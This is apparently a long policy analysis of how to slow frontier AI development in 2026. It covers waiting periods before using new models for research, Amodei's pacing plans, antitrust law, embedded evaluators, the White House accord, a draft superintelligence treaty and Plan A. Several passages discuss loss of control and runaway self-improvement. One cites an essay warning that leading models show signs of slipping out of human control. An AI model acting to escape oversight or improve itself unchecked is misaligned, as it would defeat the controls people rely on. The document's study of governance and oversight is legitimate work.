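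The 14-day wait looks like a smaller sacrifice but delays progress more if the company continues it, because it applies to every new model. It also matters more as progress speeds up. In the earlier example of self-improvement with r = 2, 14 days is a small part of the time taken by the first doubling of software performance, but more than three times as long as the tenth doubling takes. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

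Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The other estimates in the table are Lifland's.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
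| 14-day wait for every new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

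The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Lifland describes his assumptions for the longer wait as generous, because he applies the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. A company that had to wait only after major new models would lose less time.

Gould and Bostock point out that even the longest delay in the table is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h, when the driver should stop. After reading the November essay, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

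The comparison is fair if Anthropic intends only these steps, but they may be more useful as practice. No company yet knows how to keep a new model away from its own capabilities researchers, who will want to use it, and Lifland counts the chance to learn how in the experiment's favour. A company that has tried a 14-day wait can also tell legislators what a 60-day wait would involve.

### Slowing down if others do

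On 12 September, Amodei set out a plan for joint restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so, not that companies halt training. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
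2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Each company would accept the limits in the second step on the condition that its rivals did too.

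Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with the proposals on the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). This seems to support an argument Grace made in April 2026 in *An easy coordination problem?* Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers, questions the common view that coordination on AI is incredibly hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei are supposedly trapped in the race, but all four say that AI poses a huge risk, and they are rich, powerful and unusually good at getting difficult things done. Grace asks whether, if they decided together that they wanted to pause, they would really fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to check and enforce a deal. Grace also questions whether they would fail to win over China's leader, asking if he has refused to talk or if the four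 have nothing he wants.

Grace's questions usefully put the burden of proof on those who say AI companies can't coordinate. Models of racing show that rivals can get stuck in a race, but the few people who lead these companies can talk to each other directly, which puts them in a much better position than the anonymous players in a model. If they face a trust dilemma, they might resolve it with little more than a few frank conversations and a way to check the results. Grace doubts that they have tried nearly as hard as they could, and citing game theory in general does not answer that doubt.

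In their September replies, however, the leaders endorsed an idea without settling how much each company would give up, and their interests diverge on that. A limit on the rate of progress tends to preserve the companies' ranking when it begins, which suits the company in front better than the others. The four also need cooperation from people they do not control. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had dissented two days before the essay appeared, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is not among the four either. Any bargain on pace might also be illegal, an obstacle that Grace does not discuss.

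### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models resembles an agreement to limit output, so it risks being treated as automatically illegal.

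A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition is itself harmful. AI companies would have to make a very similar argument to defend such an agreement.

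On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for rules or an exemption, but they object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint.

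The plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives praising the same essay is not obviously one. The plaintiffs cite the public replies of 12 September and the July statement in which employees of several companies acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone. Such statements create the common knowledge that a conditional promise requires, but to a plaintiff's lawyer they look like rivals signalling their terms to each other.

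The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies agree about.

| What companies do | Likely position under current law | What would make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful | Nothing needed |
| Companies ask the government for regulation | Lawful | Nothing needed |
| Companies agree on safety tests or share findings about dangers | Probably lawful if narrow | Guidance from the antitrust agencies |
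| Companies agree to delay training or limit progress | Serious risk of violating the law | An exemption from Congress, or a law that sets the limit itself |

The guidance could take the form of a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, prefer this to an exemption. They say industries have often used safety as cover for rules that suppress competition, and they worry that Congress would write an exemption badly. One suggests that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another thinks voluntary cooperation is the wrong approach and would prefer regulation, because the major developers have shown that their incentives do not favour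 safety.

Antitrust guidance from the Justice Department would help with shared tests, but it is too weak for a joint slowdown. A business review letter describes only what the department currently intends to do. It does not stop customers from suing, and companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused. Companies that want to agree on how fast to develop AI therefore need Congress to protect them from private lawsuits as well as from prosecution. The exemption would have to cover agreements about when to train models and when to use them for research. It could exclude agreements about prices, wages and customers, and expire after a fixed period unless Congress renewed it.

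Amodei asked for less than this in September, when he suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Both positions are reasonable for talks about safety tests, but a waiver for conversations would not obviously protect a joint decision to delay training. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

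The companies' prospects of getting an antitrust exemption looked poor in September. The administration had complained about moat-digging, meaning that it suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request a ruse.

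The suspicion that an agreed slowdown would serve as a cartel has some basis, because it would protect whoever is ahead and could save all the leading companies a great deal of money on chips. But cartel members normally want to keep their dealings secret, and a cartel is harder to disguise as a safety measure if companies accept outside evaluators with the right to publish. Congress could therefore make such access a condition of any antitrust exemption.

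### Asking for a law instead

A law that sets the same limit for every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for such a law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
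2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions.
3. Every frontier company has to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. Companies have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
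5. Companies cannot train or deploy models that reach certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match.

Developers have used AI for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, and banning all such uses would be neither feasible nor useful. Under the speed limit, developers wait before using a new model for this kind of work, but can continue using older models they have had time to study. This slows the feedback loop that could drive a takeoff, in which a new model starts to improve its own successors.

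Lifland supports the speed limit, the tests and the evaluators, but is less confident in the fifth principle. Somebody would have to judge whether a company's safety had improved enough, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disagreements about this. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. This cap would require less judgement, but it would also restrict harmless research and become less effective as software improves.

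Amodei's proposals are some evidence against the idea that he wants only to escape regulation. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing both. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he thinks companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A speed limit would still give the leading company an advantage.

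### Letting outsiders in

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has advanced furthest. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access like its own staff's. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

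OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These terms determine what rivals can learn. Nobody outside a company can see whether it has started using a new model for research during a waiting period. An evaluator with free access might notice, but one with an agreed scope would see it only if the scope included it. A delay of a few weeks is harmless in an ordinary audit, but when models change every few months, a late report may describe a system that the company has already replaced.

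The White House turned a similar idea into a commitment for the whole industry. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies should set up:

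1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the other three layers.

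The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties now but leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

The accord's one clear advantage over the September exchange of endorsements is that Meta and Nvidia signed it too. But none of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance. They also do little to reassure rivals, because each company's outside auditor reports to a committee of that company's own board, and competitors can't learn from the audit whether the company is complying unless somebody publishes the findings. The accord would fail in a prisoner's dilemma because it has no penalty for breaking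 it, but it could help in a trust dilemma, though only if the other signatories could see the audit findings.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf rejects the approach behind both the evaluators and the accord, and argues that the AI industry cannot regulate itself. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Karpf also doubts that Amodei's worry outweighs his ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO.

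Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that governments require those supervisors, and that banks cooperate because they fear heavy fines. Pay is another problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for a job at the company they are supposed to check, but if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

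The investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for this concern. The outside investigators took no payment, but their wish to keep companies open to such visits affected some of their judgement calls. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful even without a financial interest.

The objection is strongest if evaluators remain voluntary permanently. But Amodei also wants governments to make them compulsory, so he and Karpf disagree more about who should design the rules than about whether state power is needed. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. It could then punish careless companies without waiting for Congress. But liability comes after the harm, and no fine would help after an irreversible loss of control.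 Until a law exists, evaluators who depend on the companies are still better than none, as long as nobody mistakes their presence for enforcement.

### The dispute over Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, they accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to the commitments to pause that Anthropic abandoned in February. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures (*AISN #86*, 2026).

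The signatories range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They can agree that Anthropic's words and conduct conflict without agreeing on what it should do instead, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for a pause. The charge is still serious, because a company that builds a technology it calls dangerous gives its rivals a reason to doubt that it will ever stop, and rivals who doubt this have no reason to act on a conditional promise to stop.

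Anthropic's defence is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company argues that if careful companies left the field, others would build the same systems with less care. By staying near the front, it hopes to develop safety methods that others adopt and to show that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He acknowledges that the company has made many mistakes and that the strategy works best for a leading company.

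Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and if even the best safety available is inadequate, the improvement doesn't justify the faster progress. Amodei also says that the strategy works to some extent from second place, so Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence.

The events of 2026 offer some support to both sides. OpenAI accepted embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did, as a race to the top would predict, though the Hugging Face attack and the accord also gave it reasons to do so. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause once the race became close. Since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic's departure would probably delay the frontier by a few months at most. Staying does more good than that delay only if it gets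 rivals to accept limits that slow them down, and embedded evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves.

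## What an agreement between states would have to do

An American law on the pace of AI would not bind a developer in China, so only an agreement between governments can cover developers in both countries. The agreement would have to define what it forbids, bring in the states that could otherwise build a dangerous system, make membership worthwhile, deal with states that stay out, settle disputes before a state can gain from cheating, and say when the limits end.

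*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. All four writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. The draft's fifteen articles would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing systems. In the version presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues describe the treaty as one way to carry out the ban that the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for.

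### What the draft treaty forbids

A ban on superintelligence has to work before superintelligence exists, when nobody can be sure which project would produce it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but enforcement does not depend on this definition. Under their proposed treaty, any unauthorised development beyond set limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, so inspectors have to measure a project's size.

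The AI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10^22. The ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and slightly below what developers used for near-leading models in August 2025. States have accepted limits below what they already had. In the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But each could keep up to 6,000, which was enough to deter the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their treaty.

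A ceiling on training would not work for long by itself, because the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, developers could match a run of 10^24 operations with about 4 × 10^21, too few to need approval. If a ban on research cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2-fold, they would still need about 4 × 10^23 after five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by about as much as two years of typical progress.

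The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work states must ban and which they may allow under monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

Whether such a ban could work depends on how many people it has to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that the main conferences draw about 70,000 people, but that tens of millions may have basic skills in the field. Governments could plausibly track those company researchers, whose work also needs large computers. They would have much more trouble tracking a few people developing a new approach on ordinary machines, and the draft would not be robust if they succeeded.

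American courts might also object. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this secrecy rule violates the right to free speech.

The largest revision the draft needs concerns the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence just by running. They warned that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty must also control how people use it, which requires more invasive monitoring. AI companies now report that their models do much of their research work, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably have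 to limit what existing models do, or roll some of them back.

### Joining, staying out and leaving

Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The treaty would therefore start with the two leading powers, which would have to bring in nearly everyone else within that time.

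The main reward for joining would be access to chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, while orders from non-members would normally be refused. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, because a state could otherwise join, build factories and leave. Non-members could still rent computers in monitored data centres, though members could cut off that access too.

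The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on protecting the ozone layer supports the claim that trade restrictions can persuade reluctant states to join an agreement. Its members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders, and every UN member state eventually joined. But manufacturers soon had substitutes for those chemicals, and no country could gain military superiority by continuing to use them. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive would give up far more by joining an AI agreement, and access to chips for permitted uses may not be enough to compensate.

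Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party to an agreement. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections of its chip factories in the same way it accepts nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

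Members would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that stay out, and would turn to sabotage or military force only as a last resort. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) also calls for members to use export controls and sanctions. Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, responds to the charge that the proposal is unrealistic by noting that people once said the same of nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945.

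The nuclear record is weak support for an AI treaty. Much of it is due to deterrence, which stops states from using weapons they already have, whereas an AI treaty would have to stop them from building superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good but imperfect record of preventing states from building weapons. It has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and also acquired them. The world has survived these four exceptions, but it might not survive even one exception to a treaty on superintelligence.

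A member could leave the AI treaty on 12 months' notice. Notice alone would not protect anyone, because ten doublings take only 10 months in the earlier example of self-improvement with r = 2. The departing state would also have to hand over its larger groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, or destroy them under supervision. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for such a demand. North Korea kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions, and it would be even harder to make a departing superpower give up its chips and equipment.

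### Who decides, and how fast

Suppose the United States suspects that China has a secret data centre. Under the draft, China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the United States is not satisfied, an executive council can order an inspection, and China then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. With no other delay, they arrive six days after the complaint. In the example with r = 2, six days is about a quarter of the time the fifth doubling takes, but one and a half times as long as the tenth.

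The other delay could be permanent, because the council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and both have to agree before it can order an inspection. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own site. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty avoids the problem because its inspections go ahead unless three quarters of a much larger council vote against them within 12 hours.

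Under the draft treaty, either power's inspectors can veto a large training run, so neither power has to trust the other's judgement about what is safe. When applied to inspections, the same rule protects a secret project, because a deadlock leaves the project uninspected. Letting either power order inspections alone, up to the 20 a year that the draft already allows in each country, would remove most of this weakness. As written, the treaty depends on each power's own intelligence services to catch the other cheating, and on each power's willingness to act on what they find.

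The draft also has no expiry date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can control misuse and supervise a single cautious development project. None of these conditions appears in the articles. The halt would last until the United States and China both agreed to end it, and either could prolong it because it was behind in AI development. Governments would find it easier to accept a halt if they knew what evidence would end it.

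### A slowdown instead of a halt

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, recommend a deal under which development continues, but slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project. The group presents the proposal, which it calls Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo gives four principles:

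- Governments buy time by preventing a runaway intelligence explosion.
- Companies publish how they train their models and what happens on their research computers. Customers' conversations stay private.
- AI spreads widely, so that other companies and countries catch up and no small group controls the best systems.
- Progress is reversible. If the deal breaks down, the parties lose the data centres they have built since it began.

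According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights". The two proposals differ on nearly every task.

| Task | Draft treaty | Verified slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Runaway self-improvement and secret research |
| Who has to join | The United States and China, then nearly all states | The United States and China, then states with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain |
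| Reward for joining | Chips for permitted uses | A share in frontier research and rapid growth |
| Who decides | A council that starts with two members | Each country regulates its own companies |
| What a collapse costs | A state that leaves gives up its chips | The parties lose their newer data centres |
| When the limits end | When both council members agree | When AI systems are safe enough, or never if they are not |

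A slowdown gives less time than a halt but makes some forms of cheating less useful. Suppose a secret project starts two years behind the frontier and advances at a quarter of the leading companies' old speed. Under a halt, it catches up in eight years. If the legal projects continue at half their old speed, it falls further behind every year. Kokotajlo similarly thinks smuggled chips could not keep a secret project level with the open ones. But the open projects publish their methods, so the secret one could copy them and advance faster than it could alone.

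The greater danger is that the deal breaks down. Computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so developers could restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as many chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this should worry people more if they think a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, because the stockpile could cause one. People who think the original race would almost certainly have ended in extinction have less reason to worry, since a faster race could hardly make things worse.

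Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the deal lasts and 80 percent if it collapses. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 60 percent should accept up to a 73 percent chance of collapse, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should accept at most 7 percent. Plan A's success in spreading AI widely adds to the problem, because it would create many evenly matched teams. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the most dangerous race is between teams that know they are evenly matched.

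The proposed remedy is to make each side's new computers easy for the other to disable. For instance, the United States might put its data centres in Mongolia and use chips that stop working unless China keeps sending them permission. A government that broke the deal would then lose its own gains. If this worked, a collapse of the deal would return both sides to roughly where they started. The remedy would also require two rivals to build much of their economies on machines the other could switch off.

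A LessWrong post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A is only half a deal because it explains how governments can see what companies are doing and punish a breach, but has almost no procedure for making decisions. This matters more in a slowdown, which needs a decision before each increase in capability, than in a halt, which needs one only when somebody wants to end it. The draft treaty has a decision procedure that can deadlock, and Plan A would need a better one.

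Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it does. His median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the deal in the scenario, so if he is right, governments should act sooner than those in the scenario do. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Because Chinese developers learn much from American ones, he expects an American slowdown to slow China as well. Miotti likewise wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home before seeking a treaty.

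In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) warns against giving up plan C in the hope of a global pause. Plan C is the last resort, in which careful companies use their lead to work on safety. The two strategies conflict when a company has to decide whether to stop. Stopping might strengthen the case for a treaty, but if no treaty came, there would be one fewer careful company at the front.

### How far governments have come

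Scher and colleagues imagine the treaty developing in six stages. In the first, the United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and start tracking chips. In the second, they open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they negotiate and test binding limits, and in the fourth, they put the treaty into force. The last two stages are for solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it safely.

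By late 2026, the United States and China had begun parts of this programme. In September they agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, which belong to the early stages, but not to annual reports, notice of training runs or limits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, warning that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. This position rules out the draft treaty's council and technical body, but it is easier to reconcile with Plan A, in which each country regulates its own companies with no global regulator.

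Chinese official language has become more alarmed. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that leading models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. One essay is weak evidence that China's leaders share this fear, but if they do, they are more likely to be in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance about American behaviour could change what they do.

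China's economic planning agency also said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every phase of an AI system's life, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. A state needs such laws to comply with a treaty, though safety standards need not limit the pace of development.

American chip policy works against such an agreement. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips they could not import by renting them in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for those chips if the data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule may lengthen the American lead, and Washington could later offer to relax it in exchange for limits on both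 sides. But it also supports the Chinese suspicion that talk of slowing down is meant to contain China, and gives China more reason to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors cannot monitor.

### What existing bodies could do

To stop a dangerous project, someone must be able to detect it, decide what to do, verify that the project has stopped, and enforce the decision if the project continues. No existing international body can do all four for AI.

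| Body | Detect | Decide | Verify | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Only what is in published evidence | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | Non-binding conclusions | No | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Dangers in models that developers let members test | No, each government decides | Can share test methods, not inspect | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Incidents that one side reports | Only what both accept | No | No |
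| Proposed agency like the IAEA | Misuse of declared sites, and secret ones with members' help | Could find a state in breach | Yes | Would rely on the UN Security Council and member states |
| Proposed laboratory like CERN | Problems in its own work | What it builds itself | Its own work only | Its own computers only |
| Draft treaty's coalition | Inspectors, informants and national intelligence | Washington and Beijing, if they agree | Yes | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |

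The UN bodies are most useful before an agreement. A panel of scientists from many countries could give governments a shared account of the danger, which a treaty would need as a starting point. Chatham House, a British research institute, doubts that the UN can go much further, because the organization cannot overrule its members and lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI development. The UN also works by consensus, so its members tend to settle on whatever the least willing government will accept.

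The safety institutes have more of the necessary skill, but nine countries and the EU launched their network without China in 2024, and the network cannot make developers cooperate. The institutes are also small. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it founded its institute in 2023, which Chatham House compares unfavourably with what a major AI company spends in a week.

An agency modelled on the IAEA could carry out inspections, which would fill the largest gap. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, seals and about 1,400 cameras, so states will evidently accept permanent monitoring of sensitive sites. It has been less able to find hidden sites on its own, and intelligence from member states helped it discover undeclared activities in Iran and North Korea. An AI agency would need similar help from countries that might also be its main suspects.

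States could pool their research in one laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, instead of policing many separate projects. Members would have less reason to race each other, but the laboratory would not restrain anyone outside it. It would also still have to solve alignment, and Scher and colleagues object that no international body knows how to do that either. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. Governments that see superintelligence as a weapon would find it hard to share a laboratory on those terms.

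### Objections and replies

Many people expect an authoritarian state to sign a treaty and cheat. Such a state can hide a project more easily than a democracy can, because its journalists and employees risk prison for exposing it. To offset this, the draft promises asylum to informants and their families. Violations can also be detected without an informant. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the ozone treaty, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, so this precedent helps only if inspectors have something comparable to measure.

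Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty. The draft is open to this objection because inspectors could demand the code, data and intermediate versions of any monitored model. Plan A keeps the weights private but opens up the training process, which companies guard almost as closely. Either plan's answer to Chatham House depends on leaders coming to fear the technology more than inspection. Kokotajlo notes that nuclear weapons were never likely to turn on their owners or help a president become a dictator, while superintelligence might do either, so a government has more reason to restrain itself than it had in the Cold War.

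He also argues that enemies can work together this closely. During the Second World War, American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even while Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets. He expects a deal on AI to look more like that wartime coordination, with hundreds of officials in daily contact, than like a treaty that leaders sign and leave to others. But the United States and the Soviet Union both recognized a common enemy, and the United States and China do not yet agree that they have one.

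A body strong enough to stop superintelligence could also abuse its power. The draft would concentrate chips in monitored sites, track researchers and let states attack a suspected project. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it with little public oversight. Their draft also leaves chips in private ownership and forbids states from using enforcement as a pretext to seize territory or change a government. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also accepts that large problems have real downsides but rejects the conclusion that this means authoritarianism.

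These replies do not address the draft's rules for changing the treaty. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees, and the council may consist of only the United States and China. Those two governments could therefore rewrite every other member's obligations without their consent. Requiring a wider vote for new obligations, but not for emergency limits on training, would reduce the risk of abuse without slowing the response to a sudden advance.

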